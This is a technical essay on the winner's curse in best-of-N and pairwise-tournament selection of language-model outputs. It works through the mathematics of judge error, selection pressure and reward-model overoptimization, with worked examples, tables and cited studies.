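# The winner's curse when a fallible pairwise judge picks one winner from many candidates

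## What is the winner's curse, and what could it mean where no scores are given?

The winner's curse is the tendency of an option chosen for its high estimated value to be worse than estimated, because errors in its favour helped it get chosen. Petroleum engineers first described the effect in auctions, and decision analysts later found it wherever someone ranks options by estimated value and takes the highest. Many choices involve no such estimates. For example, a judge may compare two options at a time and name the better one, with the option that survives its comparisons winning. The judge never states a value that could turn out too high, so it is less clear what the curse would be.

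A language model might write 64 draft answers to one question, of which the user will see only one. A second model can grade each draft from 0 to 100, and the program returns the draft with the highest grade. This is scalar selection, also called best-of-N, with a pool size N of 64. Alternatively, the second model can act as a pairwise judge in a knockout tournament. The program forms 32 pairs, the judge picks the better draft in each, and the winners are paired again until one draft remains after six rounds and 63 matches. Grading gives the winning draft a score, such as 91, while the knockout records only which draft won each match. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) runs a similar knockout over eight sampled answers and decides each match by a vote among several prompted models, each of which judges one aspect, such as logical soundness.

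### The curse with scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision maker choosing among several options. Each option has a true value, which is roughly what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find, but the decision maker has only estimates. Suppose that every estimate is unbiased, so that over many repetitions it would average out at the true value. The estimate for an option chosen in advance is then right on average, but anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to be lower than estimated. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even when no single estimate is flawed.

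Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the proof in two inequalities. Call the option with the highest estimate w and the truly best option b, and write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then

V(w) − μ(w) ≥ V(w) − μ(b) ≥ V(b) − μ(b).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than w. Which option is b does not depend on the estimates, so V(b) is unbiased and the last term averages zero over the noise. The disappointment, V(w) − μ(w), therefore averages zero or more. Ties aside, it averages more than zero if an option other than b might have the highest estimate. The argument does not require bell-shaped noise or independent errors.

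Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and independent, normally distributed estimates with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with 64 it would average about 2.3. If the errors in the draft example's grades had a standard deviation of 5 points and all 64 drafts were equally good, the top grade would be about 12 points too high on average.

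Effects of this size occur in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. A program kept the best-scoring rewrite if it beat the instruction in use, and they checked the gains on 600 questions not used for selection. When the program scored rewrites on only 16 questions, the gains it recorded in the first generation were too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points, close to the 9.0 predicted by a model of selection under noise. With 256 questions, the excess was 0.1 points. The prediction was accurate only on average and missed by several points in individual settings.

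The auction version of the winner's curse is older. When several oil companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them, the company that most overestimates its value tends to win and overpay. Thaler (1988) describes a classroom demonstration in which a teacher auctions a jar of coins and the winning bid very probably exceeds the value of the coins.

### An inflated estimate and a worse choice

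Besides being disappointed in the winner, a user may have chosen the wrong option. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two problems for companies that test several versions of a product on random groups of customers and then adopt the best performer. Suppose the draft graded 91 is really worth 76, while the best draft in the pool is worth 80. The winner's grade exceeds its own true value by 15 points, which Berman and colleagues call the selective winner's curse. It exceeds the best draft's true value by 11 points, which they call the global winner's curse. The user loses 4 points by getting this draft instead of the best one. Decision theorists call this loss regret, and it always equals the selective curse minus the global curse.

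Either harm can occur without the other. With three options of equal value, the winner's estimate is 0.85 too high, yet the regret is zero because no better option existed. Gelman (2026), in the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, therefore places the curse in the over-optimistic estimate, not in the decision. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were equal distances apart, and recorded both the disappointment and the chance of picking the best option. A simulation error made the disappointment figures in their 2006 paper too low, so the figures below come from their 2007 correction. Distances and disappointment are in standard deviations of the noise.

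| Distance between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options move apart, but regret rises and then falls. Regret is zero when all three options are equal. At a distance of 1, the chooser misses the best option 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so regret averages at least 0.27. At a distance of 3, it falls to about 0.06. For a chooser who cares only about ending up with a good option, the riskiest pools are those in which the options differ by about as much as the noise.

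### What is left when nobody announces a value

Regret carries over to a knockout unchanged, because it depends only on which option the chooser ends up with. If the best draft is worth 80 and the champion 76, the regret is 4 points. The inflated estimate has no direct counterpart, but two quantities can take its place. One is how much judge error the winner carries compared with an average candidate, and the other is how much its record of wins overstates its quality.

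The case with scores already implies a comparison with the average candidate. A candidate's error there is its grade minus its true value. If the grader is unbiased, the average candidate has no error, and the winner's average error is the optimizer's curse. A grader that added ten points to every draft would still pick the same one. Smith and Winkler make a related point with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The better-looking estimate is too high three times in four if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they are always the same, in which case the average disappointment vanishes. Only errors that differ between candidates help one of them win, and a pairwise judge responds only to differences.

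In a tournament, one can count the judge's errors by giving a candidate one point for every match it won against a truly better opponent and subtracting one for every match it lost to a truly worse one. Each wrong verdict adds a point to one candidate and removes a point from another, so the average over the pool is zero. The champion of a knockout has lost no match, so its total cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the champion beat a better candidate. This effect is closely related to the optimizer's curse, but it requires no scores from the judge.

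The count is crude because it gives a mistake between two nearly equal drafts the same weight as a blunder. It can also miss errors that mattered. Suppose the judge wrongly eliminates the best draft in the first round in favour of a mediocre one, and the second-best draft then beats the mediocre one fairly and goes on to win. The champion benefited from a mistake in a match it didn't play, so its own balance is zero, but the user still suffers regret.

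If a judge decides every match in a knockout of 64 identical drafts by tossing a coin, one draft will still finish with six wins out of six, although in new matches it would win only half the time. As with the three options worth zero, regret is zero and the winner's apparent superiority is entirely luck. A perfect record carries little information in a knockout because every champion has one. The best win rate in a league also tends to be too high, for a related reason.

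### Three ways to run the comparisons

In a knockout tournament, a candidate is eliminated after one loss, and winners face each other until one remains. In *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) pair the candidates at random and have the judge compare each pair K times. The candidate that wins more than half of the K verdicts advances, and ties are broken at random. A pool of N candidates needs N − 1 matches, and when N is a power of two, the champion always wins the same number of matches, whichever candidate it is.

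In a running champion format, candidates queue to face the current champion, and the winner of each match stays on. This too takes N − 1 matches, but they are spread very unevenly. With 64 drafts, the first in the queue must win 63 matches to be chosen, while the last needs to win only one. Hu and Tang's loops work this way, except that newcomers arrive in groups of four and test scores replace the judge's verdict. Companies do much the same when they test a new version of a web page against the one already in use.

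A league ranks candidates by their win rate against several opponents, so one loss does not eliminate a candidate. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, each of N candidates meets K opponents drawn at random, and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. This takes N × K comparisons. If every candidate meets every other, the league is a round robin, which takes 2,016 comparisons for 64 drafts. Ajtai and colleagues (2015) use a round robin in *Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons*, ranking elements by their number of wins.

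### Three kinds of mistake

How much judging error contributes to the winner's success depends on whether the judge gives the same verdict when it compares the same pair again, and on whether its mistakes on different pairs favor the same kind of candidate.

A fresh error is a mistake drawn anew at each comparison. A judge makes one if, with nothing changed, it prefers the worse of two drafts on Monday and the better one on Tuesday. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair. The models were unanimous on roughly a third of the pairs and split almost evenly on a few. Yagubyan had picked pairs of similar quality, which raises the figure, and he shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the reversals may come from the order rather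 than chance. Repetition helps against fresh errors. On average, a majority of 11 trials was enough to match the 50-trial verdict with 95% probability.

The 50-trial verdict can be wrong if the judge makes a repeatable error, which is a mistake it makes every time it sees the same pair. For example, it may overlook the same faulty step in a calculation on every reading. *Sorting with Recurrent Comparison Errors* (2017), a paper on sorting algorithms, also distinguishes recurring errors from independent ones, where a second comparison can give a different result.

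When language-model judges run at low randomness settings, most of their mistakes appear to repeat from run to run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output, two runs of the same comparison disagreed only about 5% of the time. Ten runs all gave the same verdict on about 87% of comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on JudgeBench, a set of pairs with objectively right and wrong answers. One of them, GPT-4o-mini, picked the correct answer in 68% of pairs. If its mistakes were independent from run to run and equally likely on every pair, two runs would disagree on about 44% of pairs. The two studies used different material, but the gap between 5% and 44% is too wide for that to explain much of it. Stronger judges make fewer mistakes, and Gemini 3.1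 Pro reached 96% on the same set.

Norman and colleagues also found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favoured one position in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an even-handed judge. Guan and Du ask the judge twice, once in each order, and choose at random when the verdicts conflict, which replaces a repeatable error with a random one.

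In Hu and Tang's loops, a running champion can benefit from the same error repeatedly. The program reuses its test questions, so an instruction that happens to suit them keeps its advantage in every later comparison. After 11 to 20 generations with 16 questions, the surviving instruction's score was inflated by 13.6 points relative to the starting instruction's. Hu and Tang suggest that better newcomers may fail to beat such a lucky champion, and they call this lock-in. Their evidence for it is indirect, and in the one setting where they drew new questions each generation, the final gain did not improve.

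A systematic tilt is a tendency to favour candidates with some irrelevant feature. Suppose half of the 64 drafts sound confident and the judge slightly favours confidence. This lean may decide few matches on its own, but it favours the confident draft whenever one meets a hesitant one, whereas isolated repeatable errors help drafts that have no feature in common. If selection for such a feature goes far enough to lower true value, the result is overoptimization. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces tilts in reward models, the models that score answers during training, to features such as length and formatting that happened to accompany the preferred answers in the training data.

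Pairwise judges may no longer favour longer candidates, the usual example of judge bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 pairwise judges, and for every one the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But they used only one set of judging instructions, and a judge without a length bias may still favour candidates that sound confident.

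## What happens to the highest-scoring candidate as the pool grows?

A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent candidate, but also more likely to contain a mediocre one whose score is far too high. A short calculation for scalar selection shows how these effects balance and gives a baseline for evaluating tournaments. If true values and errors are both normally distributed, a larger pool gives a better winner on average, although the improvement slows and the winner's error grows. The winner's average true value can stop improving or even fall if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, or if bad candidates are especially prone to them.

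### How much better the winner gets

Suppose that true values and scores are jointly normal, that true values have a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between value and score is ρ. At ρ = 0 the scores carry no information about true value, and at ρ = 1 they rank the candidates perfectly. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove that the winner's true value then exceeds the pool's average by an expected

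gain = ρ × σ × e(N),

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one.

If a candidate's score is z standard deviations above the mean, its true value is, on average, ρσz above the mean. The winner's z is the largest of N draws, so it averages e(N), and the winner's true value averages ρσe(N) above the mean. Geneticists know this formula as the breeder's equation, in which the response to selection is the product of the intensity of selection, its accuracy and the spread of the trait.

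The factor e(N) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.42 for eight, 2.34 for 64 and 3.25 for 1,024. It never exceeds √(2 ln N), and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites the classical result that the gap between the two shrinks to nothing as N grows. The gap closes slowly, and at 64 candidates √(2 ln N) is still 2.88. Large pools are inefficient because e(N) grows so slowly. Going from eight candidates to 1,024 takes 128 times as many candidates but multiplies the gain by only 2.3.

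### How much of the winner's lead is error

If each score is the true value plus an independent error, the variance of the scores is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. The share that comes from true values is ρ². The scores therefore have a standard deviation of σ/ρ, and the winner's lead over the average score divides as follows:

- whole lead: (σ/ρ) × e(N)
- true part: ρσ × e(N), which is a share ρ² of the lead
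- error part: (1 − ρ²)(σ/ρ) × e(N), which is a share 1 − ρ² of the lead

Only e(N) depends on the pool size, so the error grows with the pool but remains the same share of the lead. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the drafts' true values and the errors in their grades each have a standard deviation of 5 points. Then ρ² is one half and ρ is 0.71. The table gives rounded averages in points.

| Pool size | Lead of the winner's grade | True part | Error part | Regret |
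|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 64 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 1,024 | 23.0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

The error part is the optimizer's curse. Both it and regret more than double between the first row and the last, which means that the winner's grade overstates its value by more and that the winner falls further behind the best draft in the pool. The user still gets a better draft at every step, because the best draft improves by more than regret grows. A growing curse is therefore not a sign of overoptimization.

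The curse was about 12 points for 64 equally good drafts. Here it is 8.3, because the drafts differ in quality, which also reduced the curse in Smith and Winkler's simulation. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that such differences can never increase the selection bias when models are compared on shared test data.

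### From pairwise accuracy to correlation

A pairwise judge announces no scores, so nobody can measure their correlation with true value directly. If its verdicts nevertheless follow from a fixed hidden score for each candidate, and the normal model holds, its pairwise accuracy p determines the correlation:

p = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, or equivalently ρ = sin(π(p − 1/2)).

The judge is right about a pair when the difference in hidden scores has the same sign as the difference in true values. Both differences are normally distributed, and their correlation is again ρ. We can picture them as a random point's positions along two axes that meet at an angle whose cosine is ρ. The signs disagree for a fraction of directions equal to that angle divided by π, and subtracting this fraction from one gives the formula.

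The next table applies it to several accuracies. Gains are in standard deviations of true value.

| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation ρ | Error share of the lead | Gain from 8 candidates | Gain from 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.31 | 90.5% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 0.615 | 0.35 | 87.5% | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.750 | 0.71 | 50.0% | 1.01 | 1.66 |
| 0.794 | 0.80 | 36.4% | 1.14 | 1.87 |
| 0.900 | 0.95 | 9.5% | 1.35 | 2.23 |

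Even when a judge is right three times in four, half of its winner's lead is error. The accuracies of 61.5% and 79.4% come from judges that predict which of two machine-learning programs will perform better without running either. An earlier study measured 61.5% for the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. Lee and colleagues trained their own judge, ForeCritic, on the results of 5,000 pairs of programs that had been run, and it picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs. The two judges were tested on different sets, so comparing them is only illustrative.

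Lee and colleagues calculate how many candidates the weaker judge would need to make up for its lower accuracy. Its correlation is smaller by a factor of 2.26, so e(N) must be larger by the same factor. If the stronger judge sees eight candidates, the weaker one needs an e(N) of 3.21, which takes at least 907 candidates.

The larger pool then makes up for the weaker judge in quality, since both winners average 1.14 standard deviations above the pool's mean, but the score of its winner contains about twelve times as much error. On a scale where scores are unbiased, the winner from 907 candidates has a score that is too high by about 8 standard deviations of true value, compared with 0.65 for the winner from eight. In the draft example, both judges would pick a draft 5.7 points better than average, but the weaker judge's hidden grade for it would be about 40 points too high and the stronger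 judge's about 3 points too high.

Lee and colleagues list several reasons why real judges may depart from this calculation. A pairwise judge may have no hidden score, since it might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A program's test score has an upper limit, unlike a normal distribution. Producing 907 candidates may also cost more than any saving on the judge.

### Only the top of the ranking matters

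The normal model implies that a higher score always indicates a higher true value on average. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, drop that assumption. They write Q(u) for the average true value of candidates at quantile u of the score distribution, so that Q(0.99) is the average for candidates that outscore 99% of the others. The winner's expected true value is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

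The factor N uᴺ⁻¹ describes where the winner's score falls in the distribution. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% about half the time. An additional candidate changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, so it can do harm only if quality falls as score rises near the top. Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) never falls if Q rises throughout, and that it never has more turning points than Q.

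Pairwise accuracy is a poor way to detect errors involving the highest-scoring candidates because it averages over all pairs. Only about 2% of random pairs include a candidate from the top 1% of scores. A judge that got all of those pairs wrong would lose at most two percentage points of accuracy, but about half of its choices from pools of 64 would be affected.

### Errors with heavier tails than true values

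A very high score can come from a high true value, a large error or some of each. If value and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, a candidate that scores 6 points above average is about 8,000 times as likely to have a true value 3 points above average and an error of 3 as to have an average value and an error of 6. This is because extreme deviations are so rare in a normal distribution. Part of the winner's lead over the average therefore reflects true value, however large the pool becomes.

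The outcome is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as with many financial losses. With such errors, a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error than from a moderate error combined with a high true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises, assuming that errors are independent of true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of the true values is sufficiently lighter, the average returns to that of the whole pool, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If large errors instead become rare faster than exponentially, and true values have no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

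True values often do have a maximum. For that case, and still with independent errors, Gui and colleagues find three possible outcomes as N grows:

- With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the best possible value.
- With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off between the average and the best. Each further point of error is less likely by the same factor, so beyond some level a higher score adds no information.
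- With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the pool's average, having risen first if a moderate pool was any help.

The return can require a large pool. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates with errors drawn from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when its parameter ν is smaller. With ν between 2.5 and 6, the winner's true value began to fall before the pool reached 512 at all six correlations they tried. With ν at 30, it was still rising at 512, although by their theorem it must eventually fall. A higher correlation made the decline smaller and changed the pool size at which it began, but did not prevent it. Tests on small pools therefore cannot show that larger pools are safe.

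Independent heavy-tailed errors can make the winner no better on average than a random candidate, but they do not make it worse. The winner is worse on average only if high scores go disproportionately to bad candidates.

### Bad candidates that score high

Suppose a judge grades sound drafts consistently but nonsense erratically, giving most nonsense low grades and some of it very high ones. A sound draft usually wins in a small pool, but nonsense probably gets the highest grade in a large one. As the pool grows, the group with the wider spread of scores eventually produces the highest ones, even if its average is lower.

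Gui and colleagues prove this for normal errors whose spread depends on the candidate's true value. As the pool grows, the winner's true value approaches the value where the errors vary most. If that value is below average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking at random. In one failing case in their simulations, the scores had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so high rank accuracy does not rule out this failure.

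Selection can also fail when errors are unbiased. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true values have a standard deviation of one, and only candidates within one standard deviation of the average receive any error. Those errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of two. The very highest scores belong almost entirely to these near-average candidates, because a true value that extreme is much rarer than an error of the same size. As the pool grows, the winner's expected true value again approaches the average.

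For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which is a condition on pairwise accuracy. With very large pools, only the tails matter. If both groups have normal scores, and right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at a pool size of roughly

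N* = exp[(μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right (r) and wrong (w) answers.

This pool size is very sensitive to the difference in spread. Suppose right answers score one point higher on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, N* is about 23. If it is 1.2, N* is about 268,000. The right answer scores higher in 72% of mixed pairs in the first case and 74% in the second, so two judges with nearly the same pairwise accuracy can differ ten-thousandfold in the pool size at which selection starts to fail. The formula only approximates the location of the peak, but the difference between the two cases is far too large for the approximation error to matter.

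### Declines in experiments

The standard measurements of overoptimization come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). Having people rate enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They used these proxy models to pick the best of N answers and measured the winners' gold reward.

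As N grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured selection pressure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which they calculated for best-of-N as ln N − (N − 1)/N. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. They chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

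For large N, d grows roughly like √(ln N), so αd grows as in the normal model. The βd² term represents overoptimization, and it bends the curve down gradually because d grows slowly. For example, if the gold reward peaks at about 150 answers, the formula predicts that it returns to the level of a random answer only at about 24 million, far beyond the range that Gao and colleagues tested.

Independent normal errors cannot produce this decline, as Gao and colleagues point out. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models. Scores for ordinary language-model answers were approximately normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to dependence between error and true value, although they could not rule out heavy-tailed errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models.

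Newer experiments on problems with right and wrong answers fit that explanation. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a language model with a mathematics or coding problem. Across six reward models, right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As the pool grew, accuracy fell in some settings and kept rising or levelled off in others.

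Declines were rarer in the smaller pools that Gui and colleagues examined, which had 32 answers per question. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on the same programming task. On that task, one reward model did best with two candidates and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others lowered correctness from the second candidate on, and by 32 they were between 7.6 and 17.1 points below a random choice. One of these three was Nemotron-340B, a very large model, so size alone did not prevent the failure.

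### The limit set by training data

How large a pool a proxy can usefully search also depends on how much its training has taught it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a proxy trained on M pairwise comparisons and used with selection pressure K, again measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If true values are normal and independent, the gain grows in proportion to

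√(min{ln M, K}),

leaving aside a factor for how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new question. The K part is the familiar slow growth of selection. The ln M part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about the rest. Even a perfect learner could do no better than choose the best relevant answer among those 2M, and by the normal model this gain grows like the square root of a logarithm. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further selection has nothing left to gain.

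Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any pool size. A curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the smallest proxy size and 97.2% for the largest. The fit was close even though the gold rewards they inspected for individual questions were not exactly normal.

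The evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence that it follows the square root of ln M. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly throughout. For the smallest proxies, a curve in ln M without the root explained 99.0% of the variation, practically as much as the curve with the root, and it fitted slightly better when random noise had reversed about a third of the training labels. For the two larger sizes, trained without noise, the curve with the root fitted significantly better.

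These fits describe the height of the peak, not what follows it. Gao and colleagues observed a fall in gold reward, but the law of Aouad and colleagues would fit equally well whether the reward fell or levelled off beyond the peak. The law does indicate how far the peak can move. For best-of-N, K is close to ln N − 1, so the largest useful pool grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons. The attainable gain grows much more slowly. If the limit holds exactly, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the gain by only about 40%.

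## When does a tournament pick the same winner as the highest score?

If every candidate has a fixed hidden score and the judge always prefers the candidate with the higher one, a knockout returns the same winner as picking the highest score from the same pool, and that winner has the same error. Comparisons can change the outcome only if the judge's verdicts do not follow from fixed scores, for instance because some are random. Even then, no tournament can apply stronger selection than best-of-N.

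### Why the top score survives any bracket

If no two scores are equal, the candidate with the highest hidden score wins every match it plays, so it wins a knockout whatever the pairings. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) notes that a player who beats all the others trivially wins any bracket. In a running champion format, the top-scoring candidate becomes champion when its turn comes and stays champion. In a round robin, it is the only candidate to win all N − 1 of its matches.

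This holds even if the judge computes no numbers. *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) calls a set of match results transitive if the players can be listed so that each beats everyone further down. Positions in such a list can serve as hidden scores, so the argument covers every judge whose verdicts are transitive. If the verdicts contain cycles, the winner can depend on who meets whom.

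The following invented example has eight drafts, and the judge's errors average zero.

| Draft | True value | Judge's error | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −5 | 75 |
| B | 72 | +4 | 76 |
| C | 76 | −2 | 74 |
| D | 65 | +3 | 68 |
| E | 70 | −6 | 64 |
| F | 74 | +9 | 83 |
| G | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| H | 61 | −3 | 58 |

In the first round, B beats A by 76 to 75, although A is the best draft in the pool. C beats D, F beats E and G beats H, all correctly. In the semi-finals, B beats C and F beats G, both wrongly. F then beats B in the final. F's true value is 74, and the regret is 6 points. Scalar selection would also have chosen F, with an announced grade of 83. F's hidden score is 11 points above the pool's average of 72, and 9 of those points are error.

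Now suppose the first round pairs A with F, B with G, C with E and D with H. F wins again, this time by beating A, G and C. All three are truly better than F, whereas F beat only one better draft in the original bracket. The champion's number of undeserved wins therefore depends on the bracket, but the error in F's hidden score is 9 points in both.

As the pool grows, this kind of knockout therefore behaves in the same way as picking the highest score. The winner's true quality rises slowly in the normal model and returns to the pool's average when errors are heavy-tailed.

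### Reward models trained on comparisons

Reward models show that pairwise data and pairwise judging are different things. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that developers rarely have true numerical rewards to train on. They usually have pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one, and they fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which

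P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Training adjusts the scores r until these probabilities fit the labels. The trained model then scores one answer at a time. Because each answer's score is fixed, a knockout that decides matches by comparing these scores picks the answer with the highest score. A program could skip the matches and take the maximum directly.

Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on labelled pairs, so their curves already describe selection by a judge that learned from comparisons. Knockouts run on the proxies' scores would have picked the same winners as taking the highest score, and gold reward would have declined in the same way.

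A judge that reads both candidates together may not have a fixed score for each one. ForeCritic, the judge that Lee and colleagues trained on pairs of programs, receives both programs in one input and returns a probability for each, so a program's probability may depend on its opponent.

### No candidate becomes more than N times as likely

One limit holds for every judge and every format, including random and cyclic verdicts. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove that a rule which picks one of N independent draws makes no kind of outcome more than N times as likely as it was in a single draw. The proof takes one line. Let A be any set of candidates and μ(A) the probability that a single draw falls in it. Then

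P(winner in A) = Σⱼ P(candidate j is in A and wins) ≤ Σⱼ P(candidate j is in A) = N × μ(A).

Suppose that a fraction e of drafts contains a flaw that the judge mistakes for a merit, such as an invented but impressive citation. The winner then has the flaw with probability at most N × e. For large pools a slightly sharper limit is more useful. The winner can be flawed only if at least one draft in the pool is, which has probability 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. A judge that always prefers flawed drafts reaches this limit exactly. For a flaw in one draft in a thousand, the figures are:

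| Pool size | N × e | Chance that the winner is flawed, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| 1,024 | over 100% | 64% |

The limit also applies to excellent drafts, which a pool of eight can make at most eight times as likely. It does not apply to searches that write new candidates based on earlier winners, such as Hu and Tang's loops, where a flaw can become more common with each generation.

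### Best-of-N has the highest selection pressure

Selection pressure is a single number for how much selection changes the candidates' probabilities. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, is an upper limit, and that the true value is close to it when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice in the pool. When repeats are likely, the formula can be far too high. If a model can answer only yes or no, with equal probability, the pressure never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large the pool.

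The same limit applies to any tournament. The derivation is the author's own. Let w be the factor by which selection changes a candidate's probability. Rank all possible candidates by w, and let u be a candidate's position in this ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The winner can come from above position t only if at least one of the N candidates does, which has probability 1 − tᴺ. With g(u) = N uᴺ⁻¹, this means that for every t

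∫ w(u) du ≤ 1 − tᴺ = ∫ g(u) du, with u running from t to 1.

The function g describes best-of-N with a score that has no ties. So no rule can shift more probability to the top of its own ranking than best-of-N shifts to the top of the score's. Selection pressure is the integral of w ln w from 0 to 1. Because x ln x is convex,

∫ g ln g du ≥ ∫ w ln w du + ∫ (g − w)(1 + ln w) du.

The last integral cannot be negative, because ln w never falls as u rises and g has at least as much weight as w above every t. The pressure of any rule is therefore at most

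∫ g ln g du = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the same kind of argument to compare best-of-N with another way of favouring high scores.

The limit is 1.20 for eight candidates, 3.17 for 64 and 5.93 for 1,024. For 1,024 candidates, the N-fold bound alone would give a limit of ln 1,024, or 6.93, but a rule could reach it only by making every possible winner exactly 1,024 times as likely.

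### Comparing methods at equal strength

Random errors make a tournament select less strongly than this limit. Suppose eight candidates enter a knockout, and the judge favors the higher hidden score but reverses each verdict with a probability of 25%, independently of everything else. Let F(u) be the share of surviving candidates whose hidden score lies in the lowest fraction u of all scores. Each round changes F into 0.5F + 0.5F², so three rounds give the distribution of the champion's score. The table compares the champion with the winner of scalar selection on the same scores. "Win rate" is the chance that the winner's hidden score beats that of a random new candidate.

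| Method | Win rate by hidden score | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout of 8, 25% of verdicts reversed | 73% | 0.35 |
| Best of 3 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Best of 8 | 89% | 1.20 |

The noisy knockout selects a little less hard than taking the best of three scores. An experimenter comparing it with best-of-8 might well find less overoptimization, but taking the best of three graded drafts would have much the same effect with fewer drafts. Comparing the methods at equal pool sizes is therefore a poor way to decide whether pairwise selection is safer. To compare them fairly, an experimenter would choose pool sizes that give both methods the same gain or the same selection pressure, then check which winner has more error. Plotting a noisy tournament at ln N − (N − 1)/N would overstate its selection pressure more than threefold in this example.

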